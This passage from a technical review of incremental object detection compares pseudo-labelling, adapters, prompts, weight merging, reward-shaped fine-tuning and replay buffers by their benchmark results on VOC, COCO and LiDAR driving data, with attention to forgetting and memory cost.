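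*Balancing Stability and Plasticity in Pretrained Detector* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares *Faster ILOD* with this method on ten VOC classes followed by ten more. The old classes scored about the same, 70.3 with *Faster ILOD* and 69.8 with this method, but the new classes rose from 53.0 to 63.9. The method therefore mainly helped the new classes, which the detector had learned less well under plain distillation.

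### Pseudo-labels

Pseudo-labelling uses the old detector more directly, by filling in the missing boxes before training starts. In a street photograph where a human has labelled only a van, the old detector might return a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.85, a bicycle with 0.30 and, on top of the van, a "car" with 0.75. The developer first discards every box below a confidence threshold, which removes the bicycle, and then every box that overlaps a new label too closely, which removes the "car". The pedestrian's box is added to the labels, and training treats it as if a human had drawn it. *Symbiosis-Inspired Knowledge Distillation for Incremental Object Detection* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets the thresholds at 0.4 for confidence and 0.7 for overlap (IoU).

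Either filter can remove real objects. If the bicycle was real, it is now treated as background again. A lower threshold would keep it but also admit more false boxes. The overlap filter is necessary because a detector without the class "van" often labels a van as the nearest class it has. But the filter can also remove real old-class objects that stand in front of a new-class object or are partly hidden by it, and these may be among the more informative examples.

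Zeng and colleagues tried to recover that information. Adding the overlapping predictions to the distillation made results very slightly worse. Results improved when they first pulled the features of those predictions towards the typical features of confident detections of the same class. A second loss, based on ranking, helped more. It takes the average feature of each old class and penalises the new classifier for ranking the old classes in a different order from the old classifier. A bus, for instance, should still resemble a truck more than a dog. When a detector learned 70 COCO classes and then ten more, the old classes lost 4.9 points of AP with pseudo-labels alone, 2.0 with the ranking loss added, and 1.3 with both the ranking loss and the adjusted predictions.

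The figure of 4.9 is surprisingly low, less than a third of the loss with pseudo-labels alone in *Focus, Align, and Sustain* on a split of the same size. The papers differ in their implementations and possibly in the order of the classes. Such details evidently matter as much as many of the proposed improvements, so a gain of two or three points over "pseudo-labels" means little unless the same researchers ran both methods.

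Errors in pseudo-labels also build up over several updates, as they did on the indoor 3D scans. If every detector found 90% of the old objects that its predecessor found, only 66% would be left after four updates. Real detectors do better than this crude calculation suggests, since they can learn a class well from incomplete labels. Zeng and colleagues' results on COCO still show the cost of updating in small steps. They always began with 40 classes and ended with all 80:

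| How the second 40 classes arrive | Final AP, all 80 classes |
|---|---|
| One stage of 40 | 43.3 |
| Two stages of 20 | 40.8 |
| Four stages of 10 | 38.1 |

They give no joint-training score. The experiments on faulty matching and diluted gradients also used DETR-style detectors, so their joint-training score of 47.0 is a rough reference.

Li and colleagues point out that pseudo-labels fail altogether when the new images contain few old objects. Distillation has the same weakness, but less severely. Street scenes suit both methods because most contain cars or pedestrians, and *CL3DOD* uses pseudo-labels on LiDAR scans. Rare classes are harder to preserve because the new images may not include them. Footage of e-scooters from city centres, for example, may contain no tractors.

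### Small additions to a large pretrained detector

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers started with detectors already trained on a very large dataset, such as Objects365, which has 365 classes and over 600,000 images. They froze most of the network and trained only small additions, so an update could damage fewer weights.

Li and colleagues first checked which parts of the detector they could freeze. With everything except the classifier frozen, a pretrained detector located 99.3% of the objects in VOC, against 99.5% after full training. On Chinese traffic signs from street-view images, the figures were 97.3% and 99.7% respectively. Predicting boxes needed little training, but the frozen features did not separate the types of sign.

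They therefore ran two paths side by side, a frozen one for the boxes and an adaptable one for the classes. The second path uses low-rank adapters, known as LoRA. Each large weight matrix W stays fixed, and the layer uses

W′ = W + B × A

instead, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. For a W of 1,000 by 1,000 and an inner width of 48, training adjusts 96,000 numbers instead of a million. Li and colleagues trained these adapters in the first stage only and then froze them too. For every old class they also stored the mean and covariance of its features, from which they drew artificial features to train the classifier in later stages. The method keeps no images, but it does keep a statistical summary of the old data, so it comes close to replay.

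The method reached an AP of 56.9 on COCO with 40 classes followed by 40, far above Zeng and colleagues' 43.3, but its detector is also much larger and was pretrained on Objects365. Another experiment with the method shows how much pretraining can inflate a result. Removing the stored features and keeping only the adapters left nothing to protect the old classes when the classifier trained on new ones. On VOC, the first ten classes still scored 89.0 after training on the second ten. On traffic signs, the first ten scored 4.5, compared with 65.9 when the stored features were kept.

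VOC and COCO show everyday things such as dogs, sofas and cars, which a large pretraining set probably covers well. A detector that could already tell these classes apart before the experiment has little to forget. Specialized classes such as traffic signs are a harder test and more relevant to a vehicle.

Prompts are another kind of small addition. They are learned vectors that enter the detector's attention layers alongside the object queries and change how the frozen network processes the image. Earlier methods kept one set of prompts per stage and used the set that best matched the image. In *Parameterized Prompt for Incremental Object Detection*, An, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that this doesn't suit detection, because people appear in the images of every stage and so match every set. They replace the sets with a small network that generates prompts for each image. After each stage,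 they merge the network's new weights with the old ones, keeping those that changed most in earlier stages.

On COCO, with 40 classes followed by four batches of ten, their mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 79.6 to 64.8, while that of a prompt pool on the same pretrained detector fell from 79.0 to 49.4. The prompts still needed pseudo-labels, though. Without the pseudo-labels, the score on the first five VOC classes after four stages dropped from 74.0 to 67.0.

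*C2Path* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives each class its own route through the network. It uses Grounding DINO, a detector that takes class names as text. For each name, a small routing network picks eight of 64 low-rank adapters and mixes them, so "van" and "pedestrian" can use different ones. When the detector learned 40 COCO classes and then another 40, AP on the old classes fell only from 55.8 to 53.0. AP was 40.0 on the new classes and 46.5 overall.

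However, the separate routes may account for little of the improvement. In the test with 70 classes followed by ten, an existing distillation method scored 46.7. Adding the adapters but giving every class the same average of them raised this to 48.4, and choosing adapters by class added only another 0.3. *C2Path* also keeps the distillation losses of the method it builds on, so a much newer detector still uses Shmelkov and colleagues' idea.

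The main COCO results for the adapters, the prompts and the separate routes all lack a joint-training score for the same detector. They show that a detector can keep old classes after an update, but not how much accuracy the developer loses by not retraining on old and new data together.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Model merging lets training change the weights freely and corrects them afterwards. Monga, Chudasama and colleagues (2025), in *DuET*, use task arithmetic, which treats whatever a model learned as a difference between two sets of weights. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights, θ_old the weights before the update and θ_new the weights after it. The merged weights in each layer are

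θ = θ₀ + α × (θ_old − θ₀) + (1 − α) × (θ_new − θ₀).

The two factors add up to 1, so θ₀ cancels out, leaving α × θ_old + (1 − α) × θ_new, a weighted average of the old and new models. The pretrained weights affect only the choice of α, which is larger in layers where earlier training moved the weights further than the update did. *DuET* merges only the shared layers and keeps a separate output head for each stage. It also uses distillation and a loss that discourages updates from reversing the direction of earlier ones.

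In one test, a small YOLO detector learned four classes on sunny daytime streets and then three more at night. After fine-tuning, its mAP on the first four classes in daylight fell from 49.4 to 0.0. With *DuET* it fell only to 43.5, so the detector kept 88% of its earlier score. But its mAP on the three new classes at night was 22.2, compared with 62.2 after fine-tuning. *DuET*'s headline measure leaves out how well the detector learned the new classes in the conditions it trained on. It averages the retention of old classes with performance on combinations of class and condition missing from training, such as the first four classes at night.

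Monga and colleagues don't use joint training as a reference, arguing that the ratio of a model's scores to its own earlier scores measures forgetting more directly. That may be reasonable for forgetting, but it makes it harder to notice when a model learns new classes poorly. The method's results also depend heavily on the detector. On the same day-to-night test, retention ranged from 28% with one transformer-based detector to 97% with the largest YOLO model.

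### Rewarding answers that stay close to the old model

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a general multimodal model, which takes an image and an instruction and outputs boxes as text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the labelled answer. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates several answers, a program scores each one by how well its boxes overlap the labelled boxes, and training makes the better answers more likely. Because the model is trained on its own answers, it tends to change less than in supervised fine-tuning.

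Among equally good answers, some still move the model further from its earlier behaviour than others. Lou and colleagues therefore add a bonus for staying close:

total reward = task reward + 0.5 × exp(−20 × D).

D measures how much more likely the answer is under the current model than under the model from the previous stage. It is the average difference in log-probability over the words and symbols of the answer, with negative values counted as zero. The bonus is 0.5 when D is 0, and it drops to 0.18 when D is about 0.05, which means each word or symbol has become roughly 5% more likely.

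They had tested the underlying idea on image classification. Among correct answers, rewarding only those with below-average drift reduced forgetting, and rewarding only those with above-average drift increased it. This is better evidence of a cause than most papers in the field offer, because they pushed drift in both directions.

For detection, they split COCO's 80 classes into five stages of 16, with at most five training images per class. The table sets each result beside joint training with the same type of fine-tuning:

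| Training method | AP after five stages | Joint training | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.1 | 20.4 | 13.4 |
| Supervised, with distillation | 13.9 | 20.4 | 7.3 |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | 14.6 | 23.5 | 6.7 |
| Reinforcement, with the bonus | 19.3 | 23.5 | 1.4 |

The bonus closed more than half of the gap to joint training, and the result barely changed with ten stages instead of five. But even joint training reached only 23.5 with so few images, about half of what specialized detectors achieve with the full dataset. The model has about seven billion weights, compared with 2.6 million for the small YOLO detector in the *DuET* tests. It would probably be too slow to process a car's camera images in real time, although a developer could use such a model to label images for a smaller detector.

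### Do class names as text solve the problem?

Grounding DINO has no fixed list of classes. It compares parts of the image with whatever class names the user supplies, so adding "e-scooter" can be as simple as typing the word. If the weights don't change, training cannot overwrite anything. *Task-Agnostic Incremental Vision-Language Object Detection via Prompt Augmentation and Distribution-Aware Fusion* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector scores 48.4 when given the 80 COCO names, with no training on COCO. That is above the 46.5 that *C2Path* reached with 40 classes followed by 40, and just below the 48.7 it reached with 70 followed by ten. The comparison is rough, because the two papers presumably started from differently trained weights. A method that both papers compare against scores 45.7 in one and 55.2 in the other on the split into 40 and 40.

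Jiang and colleagues tested what happens as the list of class names grows. They used 13 small datasets, including aerial photographs, thermal images, aquariums and pictures of raccoons. Earlier studies had given the detector only the names from the dataset being tested, which in effect indicated what kind of picture to expect. Jiang and colleagues supplied all the names at once and pooled the test images. They compared a detector that had not been trained on these datasets with detectors trained on them one after another using several methods, including *iDETR* and *ZiRa*, which are earlier incremental methods, and *DitHub*, which trains a separate adapter for each class.

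| Method | mAP, names of one dataset | mAP, all names | COCO, without COCO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, no further training | 52.9 | 24.0 | 48.4 |
| *iDETR* | 58.4 | 34.0 | 37.4 |
| *ZiRa* | 60.6 | 35.0 | 45.1 |
| *DitHub* | 66.3 | 32.5 | 46.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 67.5 | 64.5 | 47.2 |

The first row is the most informative because no weights changed. The score still more than halved, and the score for raccoons fell from 68.4 to zero. This is partly because Grounding DINO processes the names and the image together, so each extra name can draw attention away from the right one. Pooling the images also creates many more chances for false alarms, some of which may be correct detections of objects that another dataset never labelled. The drop therefore exaggerates the harm from a long list of names, but it still suggests that adding a name can affect the detection of other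 classes even when the weights stay the same.

Jiang and colleagues recovered most of the loss in two ways. During training, they added names from earlier datasets and random strings of letters to the list as distractors. During use, they weighted each class's adapter by how closely the image resembled that class's training images. The weighting alone raised the all-names score from 32.5 to 45.9, and the distractors raised it to 64.5.

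With text input, much of the problem can return when developers fine-tune the detector, which they often do because it is too inaccurate for specialized classes without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy on data that was never part of any update. None of the 13 datasets was COCO, yet training on them with *iDETR* cut the COCO score by 11 points. A developer who tested only the classes in the updates would have missed that loss.

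## Does replaying stored examples prevent forgetting?

Distillation and pseudo-labels protect an old class only if the new images contain objects of that class or something similar. A developer who has kept some of the old training data can avoid this limit by mixing it with the new data during training. This method, called replay, is one of the most effective remedies for forgetting in image classifiers. It is less straightforward in detectors, because images stored before a class was added have no labels for that class.

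### Filling and using the buffer

Replay needs a memory buffer, which holds a limited number of examples from earlier stages. *TypiCore* (2026), a study of time-series classifiers, describes the standard procedure. At each training step, the program takes one batch from the new data and another at random from the buffer, then adjusts the weights to reduce

L = λ × L_memory + (1 − λ) × L_new,

where λ sets the weight of the stored examples. If λ is 0, this is plain fine-tuning. With a higher λ, the gradient on the old data counts again in every step, although a few stored examples have to stand in for all of it.

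When the buffer is full, *TypiCore* uses reservoir sampling to determine which examples to keep. If the buffer holds M examples, the nth example to arrive enters with probability M/n, and if it enters, it replaces a stored example picked at random. This makes every example seen so far equally likely to be in the buffer. The 10,000th example, for instance, has a 10% chance of entering a buffer of 1,000. Under a simpler rule, where every new example replaces a random stored one, only about 37% of the original contents would remain after M arrivals, and about 5% after 3M.

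A random sample is as unbalanced as the data it comes from, so a buffer of street images would hold many cars and few bicycles. *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting* (2026), a paper on predicting how road users will move, divides a fixed number of stored driving sequences equally among the earlier classes. Each class's share shrinks as classes are added. A buffer of 2,000 examples holds 200 per class when there are ten classes and 100 when there are twenty.

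Images with several classes are harder to divide up. De Monte, Dalle Pezze and colleagues (2024), in *Replay Consolidation with Label Propagation for Continual Object Detection*, use a greedy algorithm that first adds the new images and then removes images one at a time. It always removes the image whose loss brings the mix of labels in the buffer closest to a target. The target share of class i is

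p_i = n_i^ρ / Σ n_j^ρ, summed over all classes j,

where n_i is how often the class occurs in the data. With 900 cars and 100 bicycles, ρ = 1 keeps the original shares of 90% and 10%, ρ = 0.5 gives 75% and 25%, and ρ = 0 gives 50% each. De Monte and colleagues set ρ to 0.

### Foreground shift

Suppose a developer stored street images when the detector knew only cars and pedestrians, and now wants to add e-scooters. Some of the stored images show e-scooters that nobody labelled. Replaying those images trains the detector to treat e-scooters as background, while the new images train it to detect them. *Augmented Box Replay* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem "foreground shift". It is the reverse of the problem that damages old classes, in which the new images lack labels for old objects. Classifiers avoid foreground shift because each stored image has one label, which stays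 correct.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, training on ten classes and then adding the other ten. Every row of the table except fine-tuning and joint training also uses their version of distillation.

| What the detector replays | Size of buffer | mAP, ten old classes | mAP, ten new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no replay | none | 2.6 | 63.4 |
| Distillation, no replay | none | 47.9 | 76.2 |
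| 182 whole images (455 labelled objects) | 15.5 MB | 70.2 | 62.2 |
| 800 whole images (2,000 labelled objects) | 68 MB | 71.6 | 57.9 |
| 2,000 cropped objects | 15.5 MB | 71.2 | 72.8 |
| Joint training | all data | 75.5 | 73.0 |

Replaying whole images raised the score on the old classes by more than 22 points but lowered it on the new ones by at least 14. A detector that retains its old classes usually scores a little lower on the new ones, and the joint-training score of 73.0 suggests that this accounts for about three points of the drop. The rest is consistent with foreground shift, which would also explain why the new classes did worse with 800 stored images than with 182, since a larger buffer of whole images contains more unlabelled objects of the new classes.

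### Pasting old objects into new images

The last replay method in the table avoids the problem by storing only the objects. After each stage, Liu and colleagues cut out labelled objects and kept those with features close to the average for their class. In the next stage, they used the crops in two ways. The first blends a crop into a random place in a new image, where it hardly overlaps any labelled object. Inside the crop, each pixel becomes

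λ × (pixel of the new image) + (1 − λ) × (pixel of the crop),

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The second combines four resized crops into one picture. For every two ordinary new images, the detector trains on one image of each type.

Pasting old objects into the new images doesn't create unlabelled new objects, because the new images have labels for the new classes. Some foreground shift could remain inside the crops, since a box around a rider usually includes part of the horse. Pasted objects also have the wrong surroundings, which may help the detector recognize a class in unfamiliar places, but it can't learn from them that pedestrians tend to stand on pavements.

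When a detector learned 40 COCO classes and then another 40, this method reached an AP of 34.5, compared with 19.0 for fine-tuning and 35.9 for joint training. When it learned 70 classes and then ten more, this method reached 31.1, compared with 5.6 for fine-tuning and 35.9 for joint training. Liu and colleagues stored 5,000 crops in the first test and 10,000 in the second.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *One-Shot Replay*, stored only one crop per class. They ran a classifier trained on a large general dataset over all the objects in a class and picked one that was close to the average and easy to recognize. During training, they pasted the crops at random sizes into new images and onto plain backgrounds. They also blended old and new objects into hybrids, but used these to train only the region proposal network so that they would not impair the detector's classifier.

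Storing one crop for each of 19 VOC classes took half a megabyte in total. After the detector learned the twentieth class, its mAP over all twenty was 71.5, compared with 33.0 for fine-tuning and 73.5 for joint training. An earlier method that stored ten whole images per class scored 70.2 and used 14 MB, while another that stored 50 per class scored 68.9 and used 75 MB.

The single crop per class explains only part of the result, because the method also uses distillation and the new images contained many old objects. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test in which no image contained both old and new classes. With distillation alone, the mAP was 63.4 after adding one class to 19 and 57.1 after adding ten classes to ten. Pasting in the crops raised these scores to 68.9 and 60.6.

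On COCO, the method scored 25.4 after learning 40 classes and then another 40, compared with 29.8 for joint training. Its crops took up less than a megabyte.

### Relabelling the stored images

Another remedy is to store whole images and add the labels they lack. De Monte and colleagues did this in two steps. Before training, they used the old model to add pseudo-labels for the old classes to the new images. After training, they used the new model to add pseudo-labels for the new classes to the images in the buffer. An image stored in the first stage therefore gains labels with every update, and the buffer no longer needs several copies of one image with different labels.

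The second step comes too late for the current update, because no trained model can find e-scooters in the stored images while the detector is still learning the class. De Monte and colleagues therefore masked the loss, ignoring the scores for new classes on every stored image. If an old picture of a person holding a tennis racket has a label only for the person, training no longer penalizes the detector for finding the racket. But the detector also can't learn from stored images of bicycles that a bicycle isn't an e-scooter.

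They tested the parts one at a time on the smallest version of YOLOv8, a one-stage detector with 3.2 million weights. When the detector learned 40 COCO classes and then the other 40, ordinary replay of 6,000 images gave an AP of 14.1, barely above the 13.6 from fine-tuning. Balancing the buffer raised it to 16.7, and relabelling then raised it to 19.7. Distilling the internal features added only 0.4, but masking added another 4.0, bringing the score to 24.1. Joint training on all 80 classes scored 37.3.

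Pseudo-labels without any stored images scored 24.4 in the same test. They did worse than the full replay method on the old classes but better on the new ones. The score on the old classes fell from about 34 to 22.7 with pseudo-labels and to 25.7 with full replay. On the new classes, pseudo-labels scored 26.0 and full replay scored 22.5.

The comparison is very different when the new images contain few objects from the old classes. The table shows results on VOC with a buffer of 800 images.

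| Method (YOLOv8, VOC) | Ten classes, then ten | 19 classes, then one | 15 classes, then five single ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 36.4 | 16.5 | 2.9 |
| Pseudo-labels | 71.4 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| Ordinary replay | 54.5 | 60.8 | 40.0 |
| Balanced replay | 56.5 | 59.9 | 50.2 |
| Balanced replay, relabelling, masking and distillation | 72.5 | 68.4 | 58.3 |
| Joint training | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

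Pictures of TV monitors rarely show cows or aeroplanes, so the old model had few of those objects to label. Stored images kept those classes in training, even though the buffer held only about 5% of the data.

So whether a developer needs replay depends largely on the new images. On COCO, where old and new objects often appear together, recent methods have done well without it. In *Better Matching, Less Forgetting*, the detector with the improved matcher stored no examples but beat a similar detector that replayed 10% of the labelled data. It led by 1.2 points when the detectors learned 70 classes and then ten more, and by 2.7 when they learned 40 and then another 40. Stored examples can still improve a good method, as they did in *Focus, Align, and Sustain*.

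### Compressed features

A buffer can store the output of a layer inside the detector instead of images, as Acharya, Hayes and Kanan (2020) did in *RODEO*. They first trained a detector, a predecessor of Faster R-CNN, on half the classes and then froze most of its backbone. The frozen layers always give the same output for the same image, so the program can save that output once and reuse it to train the later layers.

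These features are bulky, with 2,048 numbers for every position in the image. Acharya and colleagues compressed them with product quantization. For COCO, they split the 2,048 numbers into 64 pieces and replaced each piece with the most similar entry in a list of 256 typical ones. An entry's number in the list fits into one byte, so each position in the image takes 64 bytes.

The detector then learned the remaining classes from one image at a time and received each new image only once. At every step, the program compressed the new image, took a few others from the buffer, reconstructed their features and trained the detector on the mixture. If an image came back later with labels for another class, the program added those labels to the stored copy, which removed the foreground shift for that image.

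They limited the buffer to 510 MB, the memory required by Shmelkov and colleagues' 2017 distillation method. This was enough for all of VOC but only 17,668 COCO images, so they compared several rules for choosing which images to discard. The table shows the mAP at an IoU of 0.5 over all 80 COCO classes, after the detector learned the second 40 one at a time.

| Contents of the buffer | Final mAP |
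|---|---|
| No buffer (fine-tuning) | 0.2 |
| Discards the image with the most classes | 7.4 |
| Discards a random image | 15.8 |
| Discards the image that matters least to class balance | 31.3 |
| Discards the image with the fewest classes | 32.9 |
| Same rule, features not compressed | 33.9 |
| Discards nothing, features not compressed | 38.3 |
| Joint training | 42.0 |

Compression lowered the score by one point, while the choice of rule for discarding images changed it by more than 25. Random replacement probably did poorly partly because every new image entered the buffer, so older examples were lost quickly, as described above. Discarding the images with the fewest classes worked best, and Acharya and colleagues suspect this kept the buffer more diverse.

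Even with the unlimited buffer, the detector performed worse than it did with joint training. It still trained on only four stored images at each step, and most of its backbone could no longer adapt to the new classes.

### Prototypes and protected features

Wu and colleagues developed a method that stores even less. They analyzed the components of Faster R-CNN and found the forgetting in the classifier, so they replayed features only there. For each class, they kept ten prototypes, each an average of features from regions containing that class.

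The first prototype is the average over all these regions. To find the other nine, the program defines a neighbourhood around each region, containing all the regions whose features have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with its own. It takes the most crowded neighbourhood first, skips any whose centre lies inside one already chosen, and averages the features in each chosen neighbourhood. A class such as "bus" could therefore have separate prototypes for front and side views.

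Stored prototypes go out of date when training changes the backbone, because a bus no longer produces the same features. Replaying them would then train the classifier on features that no real bus produces. *RODEO* avoided this by freezing the early layers. Wu and colleagues let those layers learn, but only in directions that hardly affect their output on old images.

To find these directions, the program records how the inputs x to each layer vary over the old images, in a table

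T = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ xᵀx, summed over the N inputs.

The singular value decomposition of T separates the directions in which the inputs vary a lot from those in which they hardly vary. The program then removes the part of every weight update that lies in the first set of directions. Suppose a layer has two inputs, and the second was always zero for old images. An update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), which can't change the layer's output for any of those images.

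When trained on ten VOC classes and then on the other ten, this method reached an mAP of 74.0, compared with 36.0 for fine-tuning and 76.4 for joint training. On COCO, with 70 classes followed by ten, it reached 36.5, compared with 5.6 for fine-tuning and 36.7 for joint training. Few other results in this field come so close to joint training. The nine extra prototypes helped less than the protected features. In the test with four stages of five classes, they raised the mAP over all twenty classes from 64.3 to 65.7 but lowered it on the first five by 1.3 points.

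The results were weaker over many small updates. When the detector learned ten classes and then ten more one at a time, its final score was 62.5, almost 14 points below joint training.

### Generated images

A developer can also replace stored images with artificial ones. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generative Replay for Class Incremental Object Detection*, generated theirs with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public text-to-image model. Earlier researchers had tried to control where each object appeared in a generated scene. Zhang and colleagues considered this unnecessary because detectors mostly forget how to classify objects, not how to locate them. They prompted the model for "a realistic clear photo" of each old class, which usually produced a picture of a single object.

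The old detector then drew the boxes. They kept an image only if the detector found at least one object of the requested class and had a confidence of 0.9 or more in every such box. They also generated images of the new classes, because otherwise the old classes would have come mainly from generated images and the new ones from real photographs, and the detector could have learned to tell generated images from photographs instead of telling the objects apart.

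The method also favored pictures that might cause confusion between old and new classes. A second detector, trained only on the new classes, checked the generated pictures of old classes. If it detected a dog with high confidence where the old detector detected a cat, the method was more likely to use that picture. The old detector checked the pictures of new classes in the same way.

When the detector learned ten VOC classes and then another ten, the mAP was 75.8, compared with 34.9 for fine-tuning and 76.9 for joint training. The generated images helped most over several updates. When the detector learned ten classes and then two batches of five, the mAP on the first ten was 58.8 with pseudo-labels alone. Adding generated images raised it to 71.6, and choosing confusing ones raised it to 71.9.

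These figures depend on a generator trained on a lot of relevant data. For the VOC tests, Zhang and colleagues had further trained Stable Diffusion on COCO, which includes real photographs of all 20 VOC classes that the detector was supposed to remember. For the COCO tests, they trained it on VOC, which covers only a quarter of COCO's classes. When the detector learned 40 COCO classes and then another 40, the method scored 35.6, against 40.2 for joint training, and was only 1.2 points better than an earlier method without generated images. A generator would presumably help less with objects that are rare in its own training data, such as unusual construction vehicles, and those are the classes for which a developer most needs extra examples.

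### How much memory do these methods save?

The VOC test with ten classes followed by ten more is the best shared test for comparing the methods. Yang et al. and Liu et al. report their buffer sizes. The other sizes below are estimates.

| Method | What it keeps of ten old classes | Size | Fine-tuning | With the method | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One-Shot Replay* | 10 crops | 0.3 MB | 51.3 | 69.8 | 73.5 |
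| *Augmented Box Replay* | 2,000 crops | 15.5 MB | 32.9 | 72.0 | 74.3 |
| De Monte and colleagues | 800 relabelled images | about 68 MB | 36.4 | 72.5 | 78.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | 100 prototypes | about 5 MB, plus the tables T | 36.0 | 74.0 | 76.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | an image generator | about 2 GB | 34.9 | 75.8 | 76.9 |

Liu and colleagues' buffers work out to 85 KB per whole image and about 8 KB per crop. *RODEO* stores 17,668 images as compressed features in 510 MB, or 29 KB each, which is about a third of the size of a VOC photograph. The crops in *One-Shot Replay* are larger than Liu and colleagues', at around 30 KB, probably because easily recognized objects tend to be big and fully visible.

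The estimate for the prototypes assumes the usual feature size in Faster R-CNN, which is 7 × 7 × 256 numbers at four bytes each, or 50 KB. The tables for protecting the features probably need far more space. Some backbone layers take 4,608 inputs at a time, so the table T for one such layer has 4,608 × 4,608 entries and takes up 85 MB, which is more than the 800 photographs in *Augmented Box Replay* do.

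The generator has about a billion weights and takes up roughly 2 GB at two bytes per weight. The full VOC training set has around 5,000 images and would fit in 425 MB. The generator therefore takes up more space than the images it replaces in this test, but its size doesn't grow as the detector learns more classes.

These savings matter for a small device that learns by itself, but they are unlikely to matter to a company that trains its detector in a data centre, where 2 GB is trivial. Such a company would have better reasons to avoid whole images, such as foreground shift or privacy. Crops help with foreground shift but not necessarily with privacy, since a crop of a pedestrian still shows a person. Yang and colleagues point out that the crops don't have to come from the original data, so a developer who has lost access to it could collect new ones.

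### Rare classes and poor samples

Replay protects only what is in the buffer. If one image in 1,000 shows a tractor, a random buffer of 6,000 images contains about six tractor images. A detector that replays four images per step trains on one of them roughly every 250 steps. A balanced buffer would keep more tractor images if the old data had more, but it can't add variety that the old data lacked. De Monte and colleagues note that balancing may even require using the same image several times.

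A detector can also learn the wrong thing from a few examples. In the strict test of *One-Shot Replay*, where the detector learns ten classes and then ten more, Yang and colleagues replaced their selected crops with randomly chosen ones. The mAP fell from 61.6 to 57.1, the same score as distillation without crops. Some of the random crops showed objects that were partly hidden and hard to recognize without their surroundings.

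Selecting typical examples solves that problem but may leave the detector prone to forgetting unusual cases. A crop close to the class average helps it remember an ordinary pedestrian but does little to help it remember a person in a wheelchair or a child behind a parked car. *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting* instead stores the sequences in which the model's internal features for road users deviate most from the average, which favours busy scenes and varied movement. With a buffer of reasonable size, a mixture of typical and unusual examples seems safer than either alone, though none of these experiments tests that.

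Replaying more images per step from a limited buffer doesn't reliably help. When Acharya and colleagues replayed twelve compressed images per step instead of four, the final mAP rose from 61.7 to 66.7 on VOC but fell from 32.9 to 28.9 on COCO. They suspect that the extra COCO images contained many unlabelled objects, which training treated as background. Overfitting could also explain the result, because the buffer held all of the VOC images but only a fraction of COCO.

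The losses grow over a series of updates. Yang and colleagues divided the VOC classes into four groups that shared no images. With replay, the first group's score fell from 67.6 to 43.6 as the detector learned the other three. With distillation alone, it ended at 21.9. Larger buffers reduce the losses but don't eliminate them. *Augmented Box Replay*, which stores 2,000 crops, scored 72.0 when the detector learned ten new VOC classes together and 58.9 when it learned them one at a time. Buffer size matters most in such sequences. When De Monte and colleagues halved their buffer to 400 images in the test that added five classes one at a time, their full method's score fell from 58.3 to 52.5.

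### Retraining on everything

If the buffer holds all the old data and the developer trains on old and new images together from the start, replay becomes full retraining. The result no longer depends on which old examples were stored, and the detector has no earlier stage to forget because it learns all the classes together. Rare classes remain hard to learn, but no harder than before the update.

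The most obvious drawback of full retraining is computing time. In the COCO experiment of Acharya and colleagues, one full training run took about 22 hours, so retraining after each of the 40 added classes would have taken 873 hours. *RODEO* learned all 40 in 22 hours. However, waiting for all 40 classes and retraining once would also take about 22 hours, and would give an mAP of 42.0 instead of *RODEO*'s 32.9. The saving comes entirely from frequent updates, so a company that releases a new detector a few times a year has much less to gain from replay than a robot that must learn a new object every day.

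Storage and privacy can be more serious obstacles with driving data than with VOC. A fleet's recordings are far larger, and a company may have to delete some of them after a time. It can then no longer retrain on everything it recorded, and it may also have to delete crops or features taken from the deleted images.

The old images also lack labels for the new class. If a company trains on its archive together with the new e-scooter images without first labelling the e-scooters in the archive, it creates foreground shift on a large scale, because the archive probably contains many more images than the new data. The detector might detect the old classes as well as before and still learn the new one badly.

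Checking a million archived images by hand for e-scooters alone would take about 2,800 hours at ten seconds per image. The company could instead train a first detector on the new images and use it to search the archive, as De Monte and colleagues did with their buffer. People would then check only the images where it detects an e-scooter. But the e-scooters it misses would stay unlabelled, and the final detector would learn to miss them too.

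## How much do detectors forget on driving data?

VOC and COCO consist of everyday photographs. To test whether forgetting is as severe in street scenes, Khan and colleagues used LiDAR scans from two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They added classes in stages, supplied labels only for the current classes and replayed no old examples.

### Fine-tuning without protection

nuScenes has 28,130 training scans with about 945,000 labelled objects in ten classes. Khan and colleagues first trained a transformer detector called Uni3DETR on cars, trailers and construction vehicles. They then fine-tuned it on trucks, buses and pedestrians, and after that on motorcycles, bicycles, traffic cones and barriers.

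| Class | AP when learned | One update later | Two updates later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 81.6 | 24.5 | 0.0 |
| Trailer | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Construction vehicle | 22.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Truck | 49.9 | 0.0 | not reached |
| Bus | 64.0 | 0.0 | not reached |
| Pedestrian | 61.6 | 0.0 | not reached |

The mAP of the first three classes fell from 46.28 to 8.18 after one update and to 0.00 after two. Car detection lasted longest, perhaps because the first stage contained twenty times as many cars as trailers.

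KITTI is much smaller, with 3,712 training scans. The detector learned cars, pedestrians and cyclists first, then vans and trucks. On KITTI's "Easy" objects, the mAP of the first three classes fell from 79.04 to 0.06. The AP fell to 0.17 for cars and to zero for pedestrians and cyclists.

Khan and colleagues used a tenth of the usual learning rate for these fine-tuning runs, which should have limited the forgetting. They also froze the output layer for the old classes, so all the forgetting came from changes in the weights that all classes share.

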